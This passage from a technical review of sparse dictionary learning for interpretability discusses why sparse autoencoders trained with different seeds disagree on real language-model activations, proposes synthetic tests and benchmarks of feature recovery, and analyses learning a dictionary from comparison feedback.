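| Local optima | Stays there, with a lower loss than random starts reach | May succeed |
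| Activations do not follow the model | Impossible, since no true dictionary exists | Methods and seeds may keep disagreeing |

The first three rows require synthetic data. The table also shows that when a single algorithm fails, we can't tell whether the cause is computational hardness or local optima. Hardness is plausible only if many different methods fail over the same range of N, m and s, and the boundary of that range moves with d as the theory predicts. None of the experiments described here found such a boundary.

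The evidence for a problem with the objective or the training procedure is stronger. Bal's autoencoders reconstructed better while recovering less, and ConSDL succeeded on data on which the other autoencoders failed. On Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues changed parts of ConSDL separately. With plain ℓ1 sparse coding, agreement between seeds was 0.29, and 9,767 of 12,288 atoms were never active. Refitting the coefficients without the penalty raised agreement to 0.84 and left no inactive atoms, although 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates. The activations and the number of atoms stayed the same, so neither hardness nor a failure of the model can explain the change.

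The remaining disagreement could come from the activations. ConSDL recovers synthetic dictionaries almost perfectly, but its runs agree less well on real models. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more features, more unequal feature frequencies, or features that are not single directions. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that features which vary between seeds carry little of the signal and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Features would vary in this way if two or more dictionaries fit the same subspace almost equally well, as in the four-atom example with dependent supports.

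One could test this by generating two sets of artificial activations from a learned dictionary, the first using the codes found in the real data and the second using codes in which each feature is active just as often but independently of the others. If training runs with different seeds learn the same features from the second set but not the first, dependence between features is the cause. If they learn the same features from each set but not from real activations, the cause lies in the part of the real activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct.

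Such tests need scores that measure recovery. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides large synthetic datasets with known directions and checks whether each latent tracks a different feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these data to test benchmarks. It compares 35 trained autoencoders with versions that have random or shuffled weights, and with an oracle that has the true directions and codes. A benchmark that measures recovery should rank the oracle first.

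### Learning from comparisons instead of samples

All the barriers assume that the learner only observes samples. *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback* (Kumar, 2025) studies a learner that receives comparisons from an agent, such as a person or a language model. The agent chooses three codes, α, β and ζ, and states whether Aα is closer to Aβ or to Aζ, or equally close to both.

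Each tie gives one linear equation in the entries of AᵀA, the matrix of inner products between atoms. Codes with one or two nonzeros are enough. Comparing a multiple of one atom with another atom gives the ratio of their lengths. Comparing the sum of two atoms with a multiple of a third then gives the inner product of the first two. This takes m − 1 ties for the lengths and m(m−1)/2 for the inner products. The total, m(m+1)/2 − 1, equals Kumar's upper bound for sparse codes.

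For m = 65,536, the total is about 2.1 billion comparisons. If the agent may use dense codes, the matrix's low rank reduces the number to about d²/2 + m, or 8.5 million for d = 4,096. In a 10-dimensional example, 55 comparisons were enough to match the prediction error of the true matrix, but very sparse random codes gave poor results.

The equations are linear, so this approach avoids the search that makes dictionary learning hard, but it recovers only AᵀA. That determines the atoms up to a common rotation, and fixing the rotation takes additional activations whose codes are known. The agent must also construct exact ties between combinations of features, which is possible only if it already has the dictionary or something equivalent. Kumar's experiments with language models therefore used dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had already learned. Such feedback can transfer a known dictionary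 to another learner, but it does not reveal features that nobody has identified.
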